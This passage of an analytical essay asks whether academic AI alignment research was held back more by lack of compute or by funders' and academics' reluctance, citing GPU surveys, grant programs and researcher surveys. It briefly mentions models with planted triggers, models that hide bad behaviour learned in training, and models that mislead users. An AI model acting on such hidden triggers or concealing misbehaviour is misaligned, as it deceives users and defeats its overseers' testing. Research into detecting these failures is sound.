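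The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cybersecurity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

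These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the real delay would be seven or eight months. But the private tests can overstate the gap, because outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores.

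A delay of four to eight months is short compared with a three-year grant. An academic who learns of a failure in a closed model could probably study an equally capable open model before the project ends. The amount of hardware required may also fall quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

But models with similar capabilities can behave differently. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, but a different company trained it. If Opus 4.6 tends to mislead users because of something in Anthropic's training, GLM-5.2 may not. Researchers can use the open model to study how such failures arise in general, but only Anthropic can give them the access they need to look for the cause inside Opus 4.6.

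## How many academic researchers were held back by compute

In a 2021 survey, more than half of the language researchers who responded had recently been unable to run an important experiment because they lacked compute. But in a 2022 survey of researchers from all areas of AI, respondents named people and data as limits on their work more often than compute. The two results are compatible because most AI research needs only modest hardware, and only a small minority of researchers need much more.

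### Who built the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 650 notable machine learning models, focusing on the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams of only company researchers built around 81% in 2022. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

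These percentages measure who built large models, so they don't show how many academics wanted to build one but couldn't. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to money, engineering skill and access to clusters, but also to academics' more varied interests, which often require little compute. A professor who prefers another topic lowers the academic share just as much as one who can't get GPUs. The academic share also excludes joint projects with companies, which have made up about 20% of large models since 2012.

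Hardware is a more direct measure. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams had, though a few companies with huge clusters could have raised that average a lot. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while some of the others had about the same as a university lab. It isn't clear how many papers this comparison rests on. A chart caption refers to 2,333, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519 and compute estimates for only 109 models.

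### Why the keyword evidence does not show a cause

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that compute was pushing academics out of whole topics. They counted words such as "GPU", "billions" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 25 subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. For language modeling, the fall was 2.76%.

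This correlation could appear even if no academic had lacked compute. Suppose academic abstracts contain 10 compute words per hundred papers and industry abstracts contain 20. If companies become interested in a subfield and their share of its papers grows from 10% to 30%, the average across all papers rises from 11 to 13, an 18% increase. The academic share falls from 90% to 70%, although academics work as they did before and may be publishing more papers. Something like this probably happened, since compute words increased by 33.0% in industry abstracts and 17.8% in academic ones.

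Commercial interest could also explain both trends. When translation and chatbots became profitable, companies hired professors and spent heavily on computing. A professor who left for a higher salary would lower the academic share even if the university had plenty of GPUs.

The word list is also a loose measure of compute, since it includes "size", "days" and "engineering". Besiroglu and colleagues report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list, but this doesn't show what causes it. A better test would compare research groups that narrowly won a large allocation of computer time with groups that narrowly missed one.

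Their count of papers about Google's BERT is more suggestive. NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. Academics seem to have been keen to study a large model once somebody else had paid to train it, although interest in language models was growing anyway.

### How many GPUs an academic had

For their 2023 paper *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced large language models. In July 2021, they emailed the survey to members of the field's main professional association and shared it on Twitter. About three-quarters of the 312 responses came from academics.

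Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. About 200 people had 9.7% of the GPUs between them, an average of five to six each, while the 15 best-equipped averaged about 640. Large companies had the most GPUs per researcher, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant because they came mostly from a few extreme cases.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether a lack of compute had prevented respondents from running experiments important to their projects in the past year, and 57.4% said yes while 36.2% said no. This may overstate the problem, because people frustrated about compute had more reason to respond. The answers depended on what people were trying to do. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments.

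*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 about how much compute they could use for a single project. It received 50 responses from 35 institutions, mostly from doctoral students who heard about the survey through Twitter, Slack or word of mouth. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days.

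Few respondents could rent more GPUs when they needed them, since 85% had no cloud budget. Buying is cheaper for a lab that uses its GPUs constantly. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at less than $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from Amazon for five years. But a lab with four GPUs and no cloud budget can't scale up to 40 for a month. Of the respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower.

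Published papers suggest similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Academia and industry used similar numbers of GPUs, but industry dominated the top end in processing speed.

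Only about one in six papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used, and those figures were often too low. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and could compare published and actual numbers for 140 papers. For 46% of those papers, the researchers had used more GPUs than they reported, and for 15% they had used fewer. Some hadn't counted the GPUs used for experiments that didn't make it into the paper.

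*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 2025 with 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences. Among the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 35.9% used one or two and 11.7% used nine or more, so roughly half used three to eight. Papers with industry authors tended to report more powerful hardware.

The combined theoretical speed of the GPUs used in the median paper rose about 14-fold in five years, from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models doubles every five months, a rate that would increase it about 4,000-fold in five years. Training compute also depends on how long the machines run, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but running time can't explain much of such a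 large difference.

### Pre-training on four GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how much pre-training was possible on this kind of hardware. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days (192 GPU-days). They estimated that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days (72 GPU-days) with the same model and training recipe.

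With standard settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days instead of 18. To reduce the time, the researchers used faster code for the main operations and tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. These techniques normally slow training, but the memory they free can let each GPU process more text at once, which sometimes more than makes up for the slowdown.

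The table gives the paper's estimates of training time for a single model. They come from timing a few steps on random data and multiplying by the number of steps in a full run, so real training could take somewhat longer. The last column doubles the four-A100 figure to cover an experiment that compares two sets of training data.

| Model | Four RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Two models on four A100s |
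|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| Pythia-410M | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 24 days |
| Pythia-1B | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 36 days |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 142 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 340 days |

At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 18-day run would cost about $2,600, so the $30,000 compute budget in the illustrative NSF grant could pay for eleven such runs. An academic willing to wait could therefore compare pre-training methods on billion-parameter models and repeat the experiments. Only 17% of the survey respondents reported pre-training models with under a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues think one reason is that academics don't know what pre-training would cost. If so, some academics were held back by a mistaken belief that they lacked compute.

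The result is weaker evidence about 2020 or 2021, because one of the main speed improvements, a faster way of computing attention, dates from 2022, and an academic in 2020 would probably have had older GPUs. At the upper end, two models with seven billion parameters would occupy all four A100s for most of a year, and few labs could spare them for that long.

### What researchers said they lacked

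CSET, the Georgetown center that estimated the NAIRR pilot's capacity, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in June and July 2022, after small pilot surveys that spring. It listed 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and 3,894 who worked in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses but no response rate. The rate would be about 1.7% if CSET invited everyone on its lists. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics.

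With so few responses, the sample could differ from the field as a whole. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the survey's online archive, reports that adding 47 more responses collected through personal networks did not change the main results. But people reached through contacts may also differ from the field, so this doesn't rule out the problem.

In CSET's survey, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents also reported rejecting or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

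CSET concluded in a 2023 report by Musser and colleagues that AI researchers are "not primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access". That conclusion compares compute with other constraints, and a lack of compute can still stop a project even if talent is the bigger constraint. In CSET's survey, 57% of respondents had at least occasionally rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, close to the 57.4% in Lee and colleagues' survey who couldn't run an important experiment. Among CSET's respondents, 76% had also at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute.

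Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. But GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower chips. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The people who already used the most compute worried about it most, and the heaviest academic users worried more than anyone else. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who choose compute-heavy topics naturally want more compute. They warn that a program offering compute to everyone could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users would be the quickest to apply. However, those users' research may also depend most on the extra compute.

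### Views on a national resource

CSET also asked which kinds of government help would be useful, and respondents could choose more than one. Grants got the most votes (325), followed by compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). The preference for grants makes sense, because a professor can spend a grant on a student or on GPUs. It also counts mildly against the NAIRR plan, which offered mostly computing.

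Of the 85 people who added comments about a national AI resource, 38 mentioned compute, most of them favorably. One complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers couldn't afford to run more. Eight doubted that a compute-heavy approach was the right one, and five didn't expect government machines to stay accessible and up to date. Nine named research areas they wanted the government to support, including "the prevention of catastrophes".

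### Differences among universities

Comparisons between academia and industry can hide large differences within academia. Gelles and colleagues cite *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), in which Ahmed and Wahed argued that elite universities had crowded less prestigious ones out of top AI conferences since 2012, partly because they had more compute. Like the keyword study, this analysis relies on publication records, and elite universities also attract more students, grants and industry partners, which could explain some of the gap. CSET's respondents came from a wide range of universities, but Gelles and colleagues leave comparing rich and poor institutions to future work.

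Some of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents described extremes in access to compute. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs. A Swiss respondent was expecting a national system with about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest data-center chips.

Shared national computers mostly help the universities that already do the most research. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top research category in the United States, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the time. The average R1 user thus got about 20% more time than the average user elsewhere. This suggests that the concentration comes mainly from who applies, and smaller universities may not have anyone to tell professors that they can apply.

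Having fewer GPUs did not stop researchers from publishing influential work. For 2020 to 2023, Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the reported computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. NLP researchers could evidently find good questions that needed little compute. These figures don't show whether they would have chosen the same questions if they had had more compute.

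### What the averages leave out

An average over all AI researchers can hide a severe problem in a small group. Hao and colleagues found that only 2% of accepted papers at eight major conferences in 2022, the year of CSET's survey, were about foundation models. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 20 study these models, and a lack of compute stops 40% of the other 980. The overall share stopped would be 41% if all 20 were also stopped and 39% if none were. CSET's respondents included people in robotics and computer vision, and Gelles and colleagues say they had too few language modelers to draw strong conclusions about that group.

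Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, wrote in The Hill that AI policy should suit the whole field and "not just … a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable advice for a program that serves everyone, but those models are often the ones that matter for alignment research. They are also less anomalous now. Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers on foundation models had risen to 35% by 2024.

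The surveys also miss people who gave up early. Suppose 100 academics want to study how pre-training shapes a model's behavior, and 90 of them switch to topics that four GPUs can handle. A few years later, those 90 can truthfully say they never reject a project for lack of compute. The remaining ten are probably the best equipped, so their answers would also make the limit look mild. One of CSET's respondents said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

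CSET's list of academics had a similar gap. It included only people who had already published at a leading venue, so it missed any student who dropped a project before publishing anything. The studies by Hao and Chen are even more limited in this way, because an experiment that nobody could afford produces no paper.

It is hard to say how many researchers were held back by a lack of compute. CSET found that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry, which suggests that it was not driving large numbers out of universities. But changing research topics is much easier than changing jobs, and none of these figures measures how often academics changed topics because of compute.

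### Which figures apply to alignment research

CSET's averages are weak evidence about alignment researchers because they cover all of AI, with computer vision, NLP, reinforcement learning, robotics and "other" as the main categories. Its finding about heavy users is more relevant to people who wanted to train or examine large models. Lee and colleagues' respondents are a closer match because they worked on language, but the questionnaire had no question about their research topics. Also, an alignment researcher who only queried models through an API would not have needed the GPUs it counted.

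Besiroglu and colleagues' figures, including the academic share of 10%, are relevant only to experiments that require building a new model at the largest scale of the time, and not to theory, API studies or most fine-tuning.

The number of GPUs per academic is the most useful measurement because we can compare it with what particular experiments need. Four 80 GB A100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tune it with LoRA, a low-memory method, but fully fine-tuning it takes 14 of them. An academic with four 24 GB gaming cards could fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with LoRA, but wouldn't have enough memory to fully fine-tune it.

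Larger projects are well outside this range. The LoRA experiment on a 671-billion-parameter model needed at least 19 GPUs, which meant using three eight-GPU servers. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers. To do this experiment, they would have had to use a smaller model, compress the original heavily or apply for time elsewhere. Training the Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders would have taken four A100s about four years, assuming each GPU sustained 125 trillion FLOP per second.

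## Whether funders and academics avoided the topic itself

A shortage of GPUs can explain why few academics trained large models, but not a lack of alignment research that needed only mathematics or a gaming graphics card. The other possible explanation is that funders, reviewers or academics did not want to support alignment research, regardless of cost.

There is a fairly strong case that federal funders avoided alignment as a topic. Much alignment research needed little compute before 2019, and some still did afterward. Federal planners recommended work on the problem in 2016, and a private funder had already found hundreds of teams that wanted money for AI safety. But the programs that federal agencies then created dealt mostly with fairness, attacks by outsiders and explaining AI decisions. If compute had been the main obstacle, the alignment research that needed little of it should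 have received federal money too.

### Research that needed no GPUs

Before 2019, one of the main questions in alignment research was how a machine could work out what people want. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave a grant for a mathematical framework for studying this question. The researchers started from the observation that a machine with the wrong objective may do more harm as it gets better at making decisions.

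Their approach built on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, and the machine learns to score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards and infers the reward function from a person's behavior. The cooperative version treats the person and the machine as two players in a game:

1. The players share a reward, R(s, a, b; θ). It depends on the situation s, the person's action a, the machine's action b, and θ, which represents what the person wants.
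2. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.
3. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, given its current beliefs about θ.

Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to a person wanting tea or coffee. The person glances at the coffee, which people do 80% of the time when they want coffee and 20% of the time when they want tea. The robot now puts the chance of coffee at 80%. If the right drink has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, serving coffee has an expected value of 0.8. Asking first has a value of 0.9 if the question subtracts 0.1, so the robot asks. If it had been certain that the person wanted coffee, it would have served coffee without asking, even if the person wanted tea.

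A researcher can do this calculation by hand, and small simulations of such games run on a laptop. Research like this gives a fair test of whether funders and academics were reluctant to take up the topic itself, because a federal agency could have supported it without paying for much computing.

### What private donors paid for

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico about the future of AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, FLI planned to award $6 million of this through a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy contributed another $1.2 million, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015). That July, FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

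Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that almost 300 teams had applied, so about one in eight succeeded. The largest award was $1.5 million. The other 36 averaged about $150,000, or $50,000 a year over the program's three years, less than the $80,000 a year from a minimum CAREER award. Some grants were even smaller, such as the $100,000 that FLI's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists for Stefano Ermon of Stanford to study how a machine can learn goals by watching several agents at once.

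Grants of this size couldn't buy much computing, but hundreds of teams applied for them. This is good evidence that researchers were interested in AI safety before large language models made compute an obstacle. It is weaker evidence of interest in alignment specifically, because the teams came from around the world and the winning projects also covered law, economics and human control of weapons. Philanthropy also helped Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, giving academic alignment research a permanent base.

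NSF could easily have afforded a program like FLI's. The $7 million that FLI awarded is 2.5% of the $280 million that NSF budgeted for its core computing awards in 2020. It would have paid for 14 Small awards at the old $500,000 maximum.

### What the federal research plans recommended

Federal planners already knew about alignment. In October 2016, NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, published a national strategic plan for AI research. One of the safety problems it described was "goal misspecification", in which the goals programmed into a system differ from what the programmer intended. It called for more investment in several areas of safety, including "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", and suggested four lines of research:

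- Systems that check whether their behavior still fits their designers' original goals.
- Ways to confine a system while people evaluate it.
- Value learning, in which a system infers what its users want.
- Sets of values that a system provably can't change when it modifies its own software.

Researchers could have started on all four with theory and small experiments. NITRD also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that presented alignment as a set of practical machine learning problems, but gave the subject only one short paragraph and attached no money.

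A White House committee was less receptive to the topic that same month. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the alignment nonprofit MIRI, quotes the committee's view that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not these fears were justified. It recommended that the government work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

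Focusing on today's failures first makes sense if future failures will have the same causes, but not if the most serious ones may appear only in much more capable systems, as Anthropic later argued. The argument for this focus gave agencies a respectable reason to postpone alignment research without rejecting it.

The government updated the research plan in 2019. The reviewers kept the 2016 focus areas, according to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs*. They also kept the paragraph on long-term safety word for word. Most of the new safety material was about attacks, such as deceptive inputs and corrupted training data, and about how to verify that a system does what it should.

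The 2019 update also listed what agencies had done for AI safety and security since 2016, and no agency reported a program on value learning. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, had announced programs on attacks against AI. The Defense Department had committed to leading in "military ethics and AI safety".

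The best evidence of reluctance to take up the topic before 2019 is that NITRD had recommended value learning, which needed little compute, and three years later there was no dedicated program to report. But the list covers agency initiatives and would probably leave out an ordinary NSF grant to a professor. The field was also very new. A professor who read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 still had to develop an idea, write a proposal and wait for the reviews, so a grant might not have started until 2018.

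However, there was still no dedicated program for years after 2019. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program had its first deadline in May 2023, more than six years after the original plan. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* again kept the existing strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

### Explainability, fairness and security

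Agencies did fund research on several related problems. The table compares the main programs with the alignment problems they most resemble.

| Program | Aim | Closest alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, Explainable AI | Make models easier to understand while keeping their performance high | Finding out why a model behaves as it does |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | Provide safety guarantees for machines that keep learning | Keeping a system within set limits |
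| DARPA, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception | Protect models from inputs designed to fool them | Preventing failures in unusual situations |
| IARPA, TrojAI | Detect hidden behavior that an attacker has planted in a model | Finding bad behavior that ordinary tests miss |
| NSF and Amazon, fairness in AI | Study bias, transparency, accountability and inclusion | Deciding what a system should aim for |

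The 2019 update described most of these programs without giving their budgets, so it shows what the agencies were interested in but not how much they spent on each.

Some of this research was alignment work under another name. The clearest example is TrojAI, which studied how to detect models with planted triggers. Such a model behaves normally until a particular word or image appears, so testers can easily miss the problem. A model that learned during training to hide bad behavior would be similarly hard to detect, and some of the same methods might work on both. Explainability research could also help alignment researchers look for the cause of a failure.

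But the agencies' programs did much more to detect bad behavior than to help developers give systems the right goals. Suppose a company trains a system to maximize clicks, and the system learns to show people upsetting stories. Nobody attacked it, so defenses against deceptive inputs and planted triggers wouldn't help. Explainability research might reveal that the system favors upsetting stories, and fairness research might show which groups it harms most. The company would still need a better objective than clicks, which is the problem that value learning research addresses.

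Funders may have neglected alignment for reasons other than hostility to it. DARPA and IARPA serve military and intelligence agencies, whose adversaries have good reason to attack their AI systems, so it is natural that both invested in security. NSF has a much broader mission and could have funded alignment work. Its choice of fairness for a joint program with Amazon suggests that it was willing to support research on harm from AI, but gave priority to harms that people were already experiencing. The White House committee had recommended the same order of priorities.

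### Cheap research after 2019

Large language models made some alignment research expensive after 2019, but theory, reward learning and interpretability on small models remained affordable. If NSF funded these topics as readily as other AI research, limited compute becomes a more convincing explanation for whatever alignment work was still missing, and if it didn't, reluctance to fund the topic becomes more convincing.

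NSF's rules did not exclude alignment research. NSF describes Robust Intelligence, its main program for AI, as covering systems that learn, reason and act, including in "complex environments and social contexts". A proposal on learning human preferences fits this description.

The program has funded a project with alignment in its title. NSF awarded Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969, nearly the maximum for a Small award, to study what human preferences mean when developers use them to train AI. But the award seems to date from after 2022, since its abstract describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as central to many of the most successful approaches to alignment.

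Learning from preferences had been affordable all along, but by the time of the award, companies had used the technique in products with millions of users, and reviewers no longer had to take its importance on trust. The award is therefore better evidence that the topic's reputation had improved than that computing had become cheaper. A single award can't establish a trend, though, and NSF may have funded similar projects earlier under different titles.

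Searching NSF's award abstracts for "alignment" wouldn't show whether the agency avoided the topic, because the search would return projects on matching words between languages and comparing genetic sequences. "Misalignment" is ambiguous too. NSF gave Yorie Nakahira of Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for a project on safety and "human-(mis)alignment" that runs from 2025 to 2030, but it classifies the award under control systems and robotics.

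The search would also miss relevant projects. NSF has supported work on systems that track their uncertainty about what a person wants and ask for help when they need it. This work is similar to the game with the kitchen robot, but an abstract could describe it as robotics or human-computer interaction. A fairer search would include terms such as "inverse reinforcement learning", "reward learning" and "human intent", and someone would have to read the abstracts to decide which projects were about alignment.

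Researchers may have worked on alignment problems without knowing the term. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 for *Interviews*, and only 41% of them had heard of AI alignment. It would therefore be unsurprising if few NSF awards before 2022 mentioned alignment, whether NSF had avoided the topic or funded a good deal of it.

Interpretability was popular with academics. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, found that 31% of 327 language researchers had worked on interpretability and analysis in the previous three years. These researchers may have wanted to know how models represent grammar rather than whether models deceive people, but the methods overlap. A researcher could learn the methods without being asked to defend any claim about dangerous AI.

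The evidence suggests that funders and academics did not generally refuse to support the methods used in these low-compute subfields. It does not show whether a proposal would have done worse before 2022 if it had presented the same methods as alignment research.

### What language researchers believed

Surveys can show whether academics took the underlying concerns seriously. Michael and colleagues ran theirs in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Their results cover the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States. The sample probably overrepresents Twitter users, since 37% of respondents heard about the survey there.

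The respondents were divided about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey deliberately left undefined:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for language researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
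| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

These numbers suggest that the field didn't dismiss the subject. More than a third of respondents considered a catastrophe plausible, and some of those who disagreed objected only that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison. But respondents could believe that AGI deserves attention without wanting to fund alignment research, and the survey included no question about alignment grants.

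Michael and colleagues suggest that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they think that others don't value it and that reviewers will reject their papers. To check whether such beliefs were mistaken, the survey asked people to predict how their colleagues would answer. The predictions about AGI were fairly accurate, so most respondents knew that the field was split. A student who avoided the subject because it was controversial would therefore have been right about the controversy.

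Attitudes to large models were more one-sided. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, although respondents had predicted that 47% would. More than 70% thought the field concentrated too much on scale. Academics with these opinions had less reason to study the risks of ever-larger models, even if they had no objection to alignment itself. Some of the apparent reluctance about alignment may have been doubt that language models would become powerful enough to need it.

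### What Gates's interviews add

Gates covered a wider range of AI researchers. Of the 97 researchers, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 68% worked only in academia.

Most of the researchers had heard of AI safety (76%), even though fewer than half knew the term alignment. Gates asked them about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted it, while 40 did not. The doubters gave several reasons:

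- Developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- Testing would catch failures before anyone released the system.
- Designers would not choose objectives that led to dangerous behavior.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and perfect alignment isn't necessary.

People who accepted the argument were not much more willing to work on the problem than those who didn't. Among the fifty people who gave an answer on both points, 68% of those who accepted the argument were not interested in alignment research, compared with 69% of those who didn't. Both figures include people who did other kinds of safety research. Gates tended not to ask skeptics whether they would work on alignment, so the skeptics who answered were probably more open to it than most skeptics.

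The uninterested researchers commonly said they had other priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Some felt they were not at the forefront of this research. Lack of compute was not a main reason, though it may partly explain why some felt far from the forefront. Almost all of the 13 potentially interested researchers wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or better incentives.

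Many also thought the problem was distant, and professors have little reason to spend a three-year grant on a problem they expect to arise in a century. Of the 73 who expected very capable general AI to arrive eventually, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years and 40% mentioned 50 to 200 years.

These answers suggest unfamiliarity and competing interests more than hostility. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. One conversation would probably not have changed so many minds if most researchers had already considered the subject and rejected it. The percentages are rough because one person coded most of the answers and not every participant heard every question.

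Concern about catastrophe also extends beyond these two samples. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, found that roughly 40% of its respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%.

### Doubtful reviewers and missing applications

Doubts among researchers could still have hurt alignment proposals. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents did not consider AGI a significant priority. If NSF had drawn three reviewers at random from all the respondents, there would have been an 80% chance that at least one held this view and a 38% chance that at least two did. When most proposals are rejected, one unenthusiastic review can be enough to prevent a proposal from being funded.

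This calculation shows how reluctance about the topic could have had an effect, but it doesn't establish that it did. Reviewers can give a good score to a well-designed project even if they consider its subject unimportant, and they can reject a project on a subject they care about because its methods are weak. An alignment proposal could also avoid the dispute about AGI by focusing on failures in existing systems.

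Rejection data would be the most direct test, but NSF publishes only its awards and keeps declined proposals confidential. The number of awards is hard to interpret without the number of applications. If NSF made five alignment awards from 20 proposals, the 25% success rate would be about what a healthy field might expect, but five from 100 would be 5% and would suggest a serious problem. Even FLI, which wanted to support AI safety, turned down about seven of every eight teams.

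Few alignment researchers may have applied to federal agencies. The field was small, most AI researchers had not heard of it by name, and those who had could ask a philanthropic funder that already understood the problem. FLI's 300 applicants show that an explicit invitation could attract proposals, but not how many of those teams also applied to NSF. Some researchers may have stayed away because they expected a rejection, which would itself be a result of reluctance about the topic, while others did not need the money. NSF could distinguish these possibilities by releasing the number of proposals and awards on each topic, without identifying the applicants.

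## What happened when open models, compute or dedicated money arrived

Between 2019 and 2026, researchers outside the large companies gained downloadable models, free GPUs and money reserved for AI safety, all of which alignment work had lacked. A nonprofit opened a free GPU cluster for safety research in February 2023, and within nine months about 200 people were using it for 63 projects. NSF invited proposals for a safety research program that same month, but only two of the program's first 11 projects dealt with generative AI.

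Most of these events removed one obstacle and left others in place, so they help separate the two explanations for the shortage of academic alignment research. Reluctance about the topic could come from funders or from academics. Money reserved for safety gets around reluctant funders, but not professors who would rather study something else.

| Event | What arrived | What was still missing | Expected if compute was the main obstacle | Expected if topic reluctance was the main obstacle |
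|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, from 2019 | Parameters | GPUs for the largest models | Research stays on small models | Little research on models of any size |
| Free cluster for safety research, 2023 | GPUs and technical support | Salaries | Fast uptake, larger experiments | Few academic users |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | Money for safety | GPUs | Mostly theory and small experiments | Many alignment projects, if the reluctance was among funders |
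| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | GPUs for all kinds of AI research | Salaries, a focus on alignment | Many alignment groups among the users | Few alignment groups |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | Large models ready to inspect | Salaries, closed models | Research moves to larger models | Little change |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | Money and cloud credits for alignment | Closed models | Many large experiments | Many projects of all kinds, including theory |

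### Open models

The main open releases differed greatly in how much hardware they needed. The last column below assumes two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters in the largest version | 80 GB GPUs needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, 2021 | 6 billion | 1 |
| OPT | Meta, 2022 | 175 billion | 5 |
| LLaMA | Meta, 2023 | 65 billion | 2 |
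| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 12 billion | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 11 |

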